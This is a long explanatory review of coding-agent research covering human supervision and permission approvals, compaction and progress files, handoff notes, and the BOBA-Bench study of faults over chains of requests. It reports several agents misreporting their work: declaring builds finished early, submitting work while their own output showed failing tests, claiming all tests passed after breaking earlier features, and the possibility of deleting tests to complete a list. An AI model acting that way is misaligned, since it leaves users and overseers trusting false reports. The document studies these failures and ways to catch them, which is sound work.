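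Li and colleagues come closer to testing current coding agents. In a further experiment, they let the agent keep asking questions while it coded. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 26% of the tasks this way, compared with 49% when it had to finish its questions first. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents may also have started coding too early and learned less from the client, since they also did worse on the separate test of their understanding.

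A single late correction seems to do less damage. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld task information from the agent until a fixed point in its run. The results below are for coding tasks with unclear goals.

| When the agent learned the goal | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Never | 46% |
| 10% of the way through | 86% |
| 50% | 67% |
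| 90% | 71% |

On the coding tasks, information given after the midpoint was better than none for every type the researchers removed, although the abstract states that information given that late is worse than none. Waiting did lead to more wasted work, as the average number of wasted actions before the message rose from 0.7 to 10.4. On short tasks that involved calling various online tools, learning the goal late did not help. Late information may help more in coding because an agent can usually edit its code again. The percentages are rough, though, because there were only 18 coding variants.

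The agents in that study were poor at choosing when to ask. Each had 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, so a developer who wants questions at the start should request them.

### How people supervise agents

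By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, unless the user turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

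Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the rise may occur because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

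Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% were because the user had changed the requirements. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

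These approval figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes the change to users approving 97% of permission requests, many of them probably by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in longer uninterrupted runs, but the gap between the testers and the check is still very large. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes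 to live systems.

Users treat plans quite differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so the two rejection rates don't show how carefully people read plans or commands. But a plan contains decisions that a shop owner can judge, such as whether an order accepts one code or two, and the owner has only one plan to read instead of a hundred commands.

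Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that produced code, the rate of verified success was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert here, even if they have never used Python.

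The effect of expertise is less certain than the sample size suggests, because a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice.

### How a correction becomes a rule

To carry corrections over to later sessions, Lopopolo's team turns review comments, and bugs that users report, into documentation or automated checks.

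A reviewer of the discount codes might notice that the agent wrote its own function for rounding prices, although the shop already has one. The comment "use the shared rounding function" is enough to fix this change. If the agent makes the same mistake on the gift-card page a month later, the developer adds the rule and its reason to the project's notes on prices. If it happens again, the developer asks the agent to write a check that rejects any new rounding function outside the pricing code, so the reviewer no longer has to look for that mistake.

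Lopopolo's team took this further because its agent also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their principles into the repository. Scheduled agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't report how many violations the agents miss.

Some corrections should not become general rules. Putting the discount code field behind a small link was right for one page, but a rule to hide all optional fields behind links would probably make other pages worse.

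### Loops that prompt the agent

Some developers want to stop typing prompts. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who argues that people should design loops that prompt their agents, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who describes his job as writing such loops. This outer loop, which runs around the agent's own cycle of editing and running code, finds work, hands it to an agent, has the result checked, records what is finished and chooses the next task.

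Osmani lists the parts: scheduled runs, separate working copies so that agents don't disturb each other, skills, connections to other tools, a second agent to check the first, and a record outside the conversation. Claude Code and Codex now supply all of these. In Claude Code, the `/loop` command repeats a prompt at intervals. The `/goal` command keeps the agent working until a written condition is true, such as certain tests passing. A separate small model checks the condition after every turn.

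The argument is convincing for prompts that add no information, such as "continue", "run the tests again" or "look for new bug reports". It is weaker when the agent lacks a requirement. If the shop owner sets the goal "discount codes work and all tests pass", the version that allows only one code per order can satisfy it, because the agent wrote the tests under the same assumption. A better condition is "an order accepts two codes, and a return refunds what the customer paid". To write it, the owner has to supply the missing requirement before the loop starts.

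Osmani thinks loops may be the future of working with coding agents, but he is sceptical, says it is early and warns that costs vary widely. A loop that starts a run every ten minutes makes 144 runs a day, which cost $72 at 50 cents each, even if only three have any work to do. He also warns that a badly designed loop can "quietly" leak. He gives no measurements of how often loops produce correct work.

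Lopopolo's team works much like this, with agents that review each other's changes and often merge their own. People still choose priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the outcome. Human review of each change is optional because the team finds that mistakes are easy to correct and that waiting for review holds up too much work. That may be true of a product that OpenAI tests mainly on its own staff, but a shop that has refunded hundreds of customers too much won't easily get the money back, even if it corrects the code just as quickly.

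## Progress files and context management in long builds

When an agent works for hours, the record of its work outgrows its context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next processes an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns on each problem of one benchmark. Most of those tokens are resent history, but the history itself also grows quickly. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results took up 56% of the tokens in one agent's context and tool calls another 28%.

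Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for a completely new shop, and the agent's context window fills while it is working on refunds. A new session starts with the owner's request and the files, but without the earlier conversation. The agent finds a checkout that accepts two discount codes and a refund calculation that subtracts only one. It can't tell from the code alone whether the refunds are unfinished or meant to work that way.

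A larger context window postpones this problem, but models also tend to work less well as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports this effect in builds of up to 20 hours. As the conversation grew, a single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

### Ways to carry the work forward

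In compaction, a model summarises the earlier part of the session, and the same session continues with the summary in its place. A context reset ends the session and starts a new one that works from written notes. These notes are usually kept in a progress file, a text file in the repository where each session records what it finished and what comes next. Some harnesses instead trim the history by shortening or deleting old tool results according to fixed rules.

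| Method | What carries over | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | the task and a summary of the earlier work | whatever the summary leaves out or gets wrong |
| Context reset | the task, the code and the notes | the rest of the conversation, including its wrong turns |
| Trimming | the task and recent results in full | details of old results, unless the agent runs the command again |
| Progress file | whatever earlier sessions wrote down | decisions that nobody wrote down |

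A progress file is useful with any of the other methods, because compaction and trimming don't touch it.

Suppose the shop's agent compacts its history after finishing the checkout, and the summary reads "Discount codes work at checkout. Next: refunds." This is accurate but omits that customers can combine codes. The agent could still find that out by reading the checkout files. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a mostly complete summary makes this less likely, because the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the files.

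The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves the model working with outdated and mistaken text for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can erase details in the middle of a subtask. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now usually compact well before the window is full. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains the model to choose when to compact, for example after finishing a stage of the work.

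A harness can also keep the complete record outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event in a session and lets the agent fetch any part of the log later. The shop's agent could then look up the owner's answer about combining codes, if it realises that the summary might be missing something.

### Anthropic's design for many sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported two ways long builds failed even with compaction. An agent given a short request, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website, tended to attempt everything at once. It ran out of context partway through a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and get the application working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a session would see that much of the application existed and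 declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. Anthropic calls the first session an initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but they differ only in that prompt. The first session prepares the project by creating:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application
- a list of features, with every one marked as failing
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session has done
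- a first commit, which is a saved version of the files in Git, the project's version history

For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features. In the same format, an entry for the online shop could look like this:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "An order accepts two discount codes",
  "steps": [
    "Put a lamp in the basket and open the checkout",
    "Enter the welcome code and the summer code",
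    "Check that the total includes both discounts"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress log and the recent commits.
2. It reads the feature list and chooses one feature that still fails.
3. It starts the application with the script and tries a basic function, such as placing an order, to check that the previous session left the shop working.
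4. It builds the chosen feature and tests it in the running application.
5. It changes `passes` to `true`, commits the code and adds an entry to the log.

After the session that builds the discount codes, the log might say:

```
Session 7
- Done: the checkout accepts two discount codes. Tested in the browser.
- Each code has its own row in the order_codes table.
- Refunds still subtract only the first code. Fix this next.
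```

In the next session, the agent can see from the last line that the refund calculation is unfinished. The table shows which failure each part of the design is meant to prevent.

| Part | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Feature list, all failing at first | a later session sees a half-built application and declares it finished |
| One feature per session | the agent starts everything and runs out of context halfway |
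| Progress log and commits | the next session has to guess what happened |
| Setup script | every session works out again how to start the application |
| Basic test at the start | the agent builds a new feature on top of a broken one |
| Test in the running application | the agent marks a feature as passing when it doesn't work for a user |

Anthropic chose JSON, the structured format used in the example entry, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than ordinary text. Its documentation also recommends telling the agent that it must not remove or edit tests, since an agent could otherwise finish the list by deleting items from it.

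Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, says that a developer can build a working version of this design in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. The design's main weakness is that everything depends on the feature list. If the agent had written "an order accepts a discount code" in the first session, it could have completed all 200 features and still built the wrong checkout. A person who reads the list before the second session can correct the entry with one word.

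The agent also decides when a feature passes, so mistakes in its testing end up in the record. Anthropic doesn't report success rates with and without the design, and its account can't show which parts are necessary.

### What handoff notes save

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the value of notes directly. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after its first edit or first test result, which produced 181 partly finished repositories. A new session, using the same model or one of two others, then took over each repository. The new session received the original problem report and one of four kinds of handoff: only the files, the complete log of the first session, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. The "notes" columns below cover the last two kinds.

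| Model that took over | Solved, files only | Solved, notes | Solved, full log | Steps, files only | Steps, notes | Steps, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 50.8–51.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 53–55 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 43.6–44.2% | 49.2% | 49 | 33–39 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6–44.8% | 49.2% | 175 | 123–125 | 73 |

Depending on the comparison, notes reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 46% and the total text the model processed by 42% to 65%. Steps include both the agent's actions and the results it received. Notes had less effect on whether the agent solved the task, and only Devstral's gain from them was statistically significant.

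All three models solved more tasks with the complete log than with the notes, so the notes probably left out something useful. But the log made the first prompt about nine times as long, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000. After many sessions, the combined logs of a long build wouldn't fit in the context window.

Each of these tasks is a single bug fix, and 61 of the 181 repositories already contained a correct fix when the new session took over. A session without notes could rediscover most of what it needed from the code and the problem report. Notes could matter more in a long build, where there is more to rediscover and some decisions may not be in any file, but the experiment doesn't test this.

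An agent may also write poor notes. Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries for its own later use without being asked, and tried relying on them instead of Cognition's memory management system. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the agent then did worse. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and lost important details, and it couldn't predict what it would need to know later. A simple precaution is to store the owner's original request word for word beside the progress log, so that the assignment stays accurate even if the agent misreports its own work.

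### Context anxiety and the end of resets

Long sessions with Sonnet 4.5 were also unreliable because the model rushed to finish, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged that its context window was nearly full. Developers call this "context anxiety", though the term describes only the behaviour.

The model often finished early with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt to prevent this. Another remedy was to turn on a window of one million tokens but use only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved as if it had ample room.

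In Anthropic's harness, compaction shortened the history, but the model continued in the same session and could still wrap up its work too soon. A context reset gave the model an empty window, so resets became an essential part of the harness, although they made it slower, more expensive and more complicated.

The behaviour had largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so for the game maker Anthropic dropped the resets and let the builder work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic later described resets on that model as "dead weight". Its engineers based this on observation and published no comparison of Opus 4.5 with and without resets.

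According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code now automatically saves information relevant to the work and the user. Developers used to add such notes to CLAUDE.md themselves.

Fresh sessions may still help newer models. Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex rebuild a diff viewer (which displays the differences between files), a tool that shrinks web style sheets, and a compiler. They compared an agent that resumed the same conversation each time it stopped with a series of fresh sessions that continued from code a single agent had written. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three programs, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol on the diff viewer, they also ended clearly ahead.

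Resets therefore seem to have a benefit beyond preventing context anxiety, since a fresh session isn't drawn into reworking the same code. But three hand-picked tasks aren't enough to show how common that benefit is. The agents could also run the original program at any time and compare its output with their own, so a fresh session could find the remaining faults even with poor notes. The agent building a new shop has no finished original to compare with, so it depends more on what earlier sessions wrote down.

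### Shortening the history by rule

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a harness that frees space in the context window without summarizing. Both versions of the harness gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same tasks and tools. The control version showed the model the full conversation and stopped the run when the window was full, even if the agent hadn't finished.

The other version started shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It left the latest four results complete and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, with a stricter limit the older they were. It also checked for stalled work. For example, if the agent repeated a command that had already failed in the same way, the harness prompted it to try something else. A few other rules corrected or blocked commands likely to cause trouble.

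| Tasks | Context window (tokens) | Solved, control | Solved, with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 from SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| the same 169 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| the same 169 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| 316 from SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| the same 316 | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

In the smallest window, the changed harness solved 34 tasks that the control didn't, and the reverse was true of five. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, even though each version attempted every task only once. Three other models also solved more tasks with the changes, and Devstral rose from 22 to 53.

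With the widest window, the changes no longer increased the number of solved tasks, since almost no run came close to filling it. On FeatureBench, which asks agents to add whole features, the agent solved five of 183 tasks in the wide window with or without the changes. The share of target tests that passed still rose from 23.9% to 30.7%. That comparison is less reliable than the others because it paired an older version of the changes with a later, corrected control.

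Much of the gain in the small window came from the agent being able to continue. With the changes, it took about twice as many turns (6,517 compared with 3,280) and processed about twice as much text. The result therefore shows that trimming is better than stopping, but doesn't show that trimming makes the same amount of work more effective. Even with the changes, the agent solved 30 fewer tasks in the smallest window than the control did in the widest, so trimming recovered only about half of the loss from using the small window.

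Lewis tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't measure what each one contributed. The counts suggest that the shortening accounted for most of the difference, because it took effect in 140 of the 169 runs in the smallest window, while the harness responded to stalled work in only 31.

Many harnesses would have compacted the history instead of stopping. Lewis didn't compare trimming with model-written summaries, but Nguyen and colleagues did, running Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with their trimming method, CliffCompaction, and with the harness's own summaries. CliffCompaction waits until the history reaches a set length, then deletes tool results longer than 500 characters and cuts down the agent's old reasoning. It keeps a short record of each command so that the agent can run it again. At the next compaction, it throws away the previous shortened block and shortens only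 what came after it.

| Limit on the history | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 per task | 61.4%, $0.24 per task |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

With its full window and no compaction, the model solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 each. Scores varied by up to about four points between repeated runs, so the difference at 32,000 tokens could be chance. The six-point lead at 16,000 tokens is more convincing, because scores there varied by only about one point. At 8,000 tokens both methods did badly, and summaries cost more than no compaction.

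Part of the saving depends on how often the harness changes the history. For these models, providers charge five to six times as much for new text as for text that hasn't changed since the last request. On SWE-bench Verified, a harness that dropped the oldest messages to stay within the limit solved slightly more tasks than the other methods. But it changed the early history so often that it lost the discount for unchanged text and cost 7% to 9% more than keeping everything.

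Nguyen and colleagues argue that repeated summaries get steadily worse because each one summarises an earlier summary and loses more detail. If so, summaries should fall furthest behind CliffCompaction in the longest sessions. But the gap was too small to support the argument in their test of sessions longer than a million tokens, in which Kimi K2.7 rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster. After 400 steps with CliffCompaction, the programs ran 3.58 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 3.47 times as fast with summaries, at almost the same cost.

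This kind of task may require unusually little memory, though, because the agent can always open its best program so far and measure its speed. Some form of compaction was still clearly worthwhile. Without any, 98% of runs filled the 256,000-token window before their 200-step limit, and the programs reached only 1.30 times the standard speed, compared with 2.23 times after 200 steps with CliffCompaction.

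### OpenAI's five-month build

In the largest project in these sources, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had Codex write an entire internal product. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, it contained about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, some every day.

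Single Codex runs regularly lasted more than six hours, but a project this large still goes far beyond any context window, so the repository has to hold the information that later sessions need. Small changes need only a short, temporary plan. For complex work, the team keeps a detailed plan in the repository, with a record of progress and decisions. The team stores active plans, completed plans and a list of known shortcomings together, so an agent starting a new session can find out why the code looks as it does.

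This has the same purpose as Anthropic's progress log, but it also records people's decisions. Lopopolo gives the example of a team agreeing on Slack how to structure its code. Codex can't access that decision unless somebody writes it into the repository. In the online shop, the owner's answer that customers may combine discount codes would belong in the checkout plan.

Plans don't stop agents from copying the existing code's bad patterns in each session. The team spent its Fridays, a fifth of its working week, cleaning these up before scheduled agents took over the work. Among other principles, these agents check that code validates the structure of incoming data instead of guessing it. They also update a quality grade for each part of the product.

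Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an environment that lacked the tools and structure Codex needed. When Codex failed, the engineers looked for the missing tool, rule or document and had Codex add it, rather than just telling it to try again.

The project shows that a small team can produce and maintain a large working product this way, but not how much any one practice contributed, because no comparable team built the same product without the plans, the clean-up or the custom tools. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a manual version to check. The million lines also include tests, documentation and internal tools, and a more concise codebase might have done the same job.

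Lopopolo doesn't say what the model runs cost. A team with less experience or a smaller budget might get very different results from the same files and routines. Five months is also a short time for a product, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over the years.

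## Undetected mistakes across a series of requests

A progress file passes on an agent's mistakes along with its finished work. Suppose the online shop's agent records the 14-day return rule as done, but its code counts from the order date instead of the delivery date. A week later, the owner asks for an email that reminds customers three days before their last day for returns. In a new session, the agent finds a function called `last_return_day` and uses it. A customer who ordered a lamp on 26 March and received it on 29 March has until 12 April to return it, so the email should go out on 9 April. Because the old function is wrong, the email goes out on 6 April and gives 9 April as the last day, even though the new code has no other mistake.

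The return rule is an example of a silent miss, which is work that an agent submits as complete even though it fails the hidden tests for that request. A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. If the reminder code also stopped the order page from loading, that would be a regression, and the same submission can contain both kinds of mistake.

Code can also be correct but badly written. If the agent pastes one date calculation into four files, every test passes, but anyone who later changes the calculation has to edit all four. METR (2025) tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks and found that they often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

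Most benchmarks can't show how undetected mistakes affect later work, because each task starts from code that human developers wrote and tested. In a series of requests, a mistake stays in the code until someone notices it, and later work may depend on it. Every new change can also break an existing feature.

### Twenty requests in a row

To measure this, Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon built BOBA-Bench, which they present in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request comes from a run of consecutive commits in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a run only if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. Claude Opus 4.8 then used those tests to write a description of the required behaviour,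 and models from three families had to agree that it was specific enough.

The agent works on each request in a fresh conversation. It receives the request's description and the project as the previous session left it, and it can edit files and run code before it submits. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows even if the agent failed this one. Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent.

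| Model | All tests pass after request 20 | No miss or regression along the way | At least one of eight attempts passes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 60.7% |
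| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |

On average, the agents complete 95% of the requests when handled one at a time. But they bring only 51% of the chains to a correct final state and get through only about 39% without a single miss or regression.

The models complete 66% to 84% of the requests within the chains. This is lower than 95% mainly because a request doesn't count as complete while an older fault remains. In 18% of all requests, the agent added no new fault but left an earlier one in place.

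### How a small failure rate adds up

A failure rate of about 5% per request is enough to produce most of this drop. If an agent fails 4.6% of requests and the failures are independent, the share of chains that are still clean after 20 requests is

(1 − 0.046)²⁰ = 0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.39

By the same calculation, 79% of chains are clean after five requests and 62% after ten. To keep 90% of chains clean through all 20, an agent could fail no more than about 0.5% of requests, roughly a ninth of the current rate.

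Cuadron and Gupta made this calculation for each model using its own failure rate, measured only on requests that the model reached with a clean record. The results were 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the share of chains that the model kept clean on its first attempt. The models could therefore fail this many chains without getting much worse towards the end, although none had a lower failure rate in the last five requests than in the first five.

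The formula describes the average well, but a developer can't use it to predict which project will fail. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been random, because some requests are simply hard. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 44.

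The looser measure is higher, at 51%, because it covers only the final state and so excludes faults the agent has since repaired. Of the 1,697 first attempts in which something broke, 360 passed every test at the end.

One repaired chain comes from lkml, a small Python library. The second request had the program stop writing a colon between a name and an opening brace, but two older tests still required the colon. While adding an unrelated feature for the fourth request, Claude Fable 5 saw these tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. This broke the work done for the second and third requests. The fault was still there after the sixth request, but the program was correct again by the end of the seventh. Most faults last longer, and only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, usually one or two requests later.

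### Agent-written code and unchecked code

Agents might do badly on chains of requests because they write code that is hard to build on, or because nobody corrects their mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

To test the first, they gave models the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one that the model had written itself, retrying as needed up to a limit. Both versions passed all the hidden tests up to that point. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average only one point lower on the model's own code. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did about three to four points worse on their own code, and the other eight showed no reliable difference.

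This comparison excludes the projects where a model never produced enough correct code to build on, which were 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. It therefore shows that agents can build on their own code when that code is correct, but it doesn't measure how good their code is in projects they find too difficult.

For the second explanation, the researchers looked at the next request after a silent miss. The table gives the share of these requests that failed their own tests, excluding tests that failed only because of the original miss.

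| State of the code before the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous request passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The previous request was a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The developers' correct code, same requests as in the row above | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The agent was told of the miss and repaired it | 5.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| The agent was told of the miss but didn't repair it | 22.7% | 28.2% | 25.0% |

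The first two rows exaggerate the effect of a miss, because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests. The third row corrects for this by running the same requests on correct code. The remaining difference is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clear.

It is less clear why the broken code does so much harm. The difference was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the code from the missed one, although these figures have wide margins of error. In the shop, the reminder email fails because it calls the faulty function, but that kind of direct dependence can't explain all the results.

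Starting a new session doesn't solve the problem by itself. When three of the models continued from the same broken code in a new conversation, without being told about the fault, they failed the next request about as often as before or slightly more often. Repairing the fault seems to help much more, since failure rates after a repair were close to those after a success. Some of that advantage may be because agents repair the easier faults and leave the harder ones.

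### What the agents broke and what their tests missed

Regressions contributed to 44% of the first failures in a chain. In 85% of these, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request, typically three requests before. In 38.5% of all first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so someone who tried only the new feature would have approved the change.

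GPT-5.6 broke its own earlier work in cleo, a library for building command-line programs. The eighth request introduced three markers that a programmer can place above a function to turn it into a command, and each had to work alone. The ninth asked for a way to combine them. Working in a new session, the agent saw in the project's history that the markers were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. That commit was its own work on the eighth request. It rewrote the markers so that two no longer worked alone, tested the combined form and submitted. The two tests that this change broke kept failing for the rest of the chain.

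A progress file might have prevented this with a line such as "each marker must also work alone", but BOBA-Bench didn't carry notes from one session to the next. Keeping the tests for earlier requests in the project also seems to help. In a separate run of the authorship experiment, where the agents could see those tests, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 each had a success rate 4 to 5 percentage points higher on the next requests. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

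The agents' own tests were much less useful as a warning. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of submissions overall. An agent's report of passing tests therefore gives a user little reason to trust one submission more than another. As with single tasks, an agent can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and its tests. The figures don't show that testing is useless, because there was hardly any untested work for comparison.

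Sometimes the agent submitted its work even though its own output showed a failing test. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses from an earlier set of runs. In at least 43 of them, the agent's output included the name of a test that the hidden grader also marked as failed, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then tested how much a minimal warning would help. Whenever the tests for the requests so far failed, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed. It then had one chance to make a repair, in a fresh conversation, before the next request. There was no repair after the twentieth request.

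Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was largest for GLM-5.3, which went from 46.4% to 68.6%, and smallest for GPT-5.6, which went from 45.7% to 46.8%. Seven of the ten gains were statistically significant.

The repairs also increased the share of chains with at least one regression for every model, by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the repairing session had to work out unfamiliar code before changing it. They added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

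A more informative message works better. In experiments where the original conversation continued, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after the bare message and 46% when the message also named the failing tests. Kimi K3 improved by about the same amount. It took about three rounds of the bare message to repair as many misses as naming the tests did in one, and more than 40% of the misses remained after eight rounds. The shop's owner would therefore do better to write "the email for the lamp gives 9 April, but it should be 12 April" than "the reminders are wrong".

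The 59% depends on a warning after every failure, and in this experiment the hidden tests supplied those warnings. A person would overlook some faults and report others that don't exist. Rare false alarms do little harm. In a test with two models in continuing conversations, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit.

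### Why these reviewers failed when critics helped

Review by another model did not reliably replace the hidden tests. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished submissions, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were too lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models were too strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work.

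Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, would be hard to rely on. It accepted 77% of the wrong submissions and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. In 1,000 submissions with the usual failure rate of 8.6%, it would catch at most about 20 of the 86 wrong ones and reject about 71 of the 914 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that critics improved results. Both studies allowed running code, so that can't explain the difference. In BOBA-Bench, the reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the program in 94% to 98% of reviews.

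Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could only accept, reject or abstain, and the score depended on whether that verdict was right. Zhang and colleagues instead scored the agent's work after the agent had responded to a critic's findings. If the critic objected, the harness told the agent which requirements the work didn't meet. On the task of finding dates in log lines, for example, the critic found that the work met seven of eight requirements and reported a line that the search pattern had missed.

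The agent can try that line itself, whereas a bare rejection gives it nothing to check. So a critic whose overall verdicts are often wrong can still be useful if some of its findings are right and the false ones rarely lead the agent to damage correct code. The agent made more repairs when the message named the failing tests, which fits this explanation. However, those tests were always real evidence of failure, and a critic's findings may not be.

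The tasks may also matter. Without a critic, the agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so a critic had many more mistakes to find. Many of the wrong submissions in BOBA-Bench had already passed their authors' own tests, so the remaining faults were probably less obvious. Nobody has yet compared a bare verdict with detailed findings from the same reviewer on the same code, so it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the form of the reviewer's answer.

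### How far the results apply

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 420 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The minimal harness is probably not the main problem, because on a subset of 58, four models completed no more chains with Codex, OpenHands or a third harness called pi than with it. But nobody tried the finished features between requests, as a shop owner might, and a person would have noticed some of the faults.

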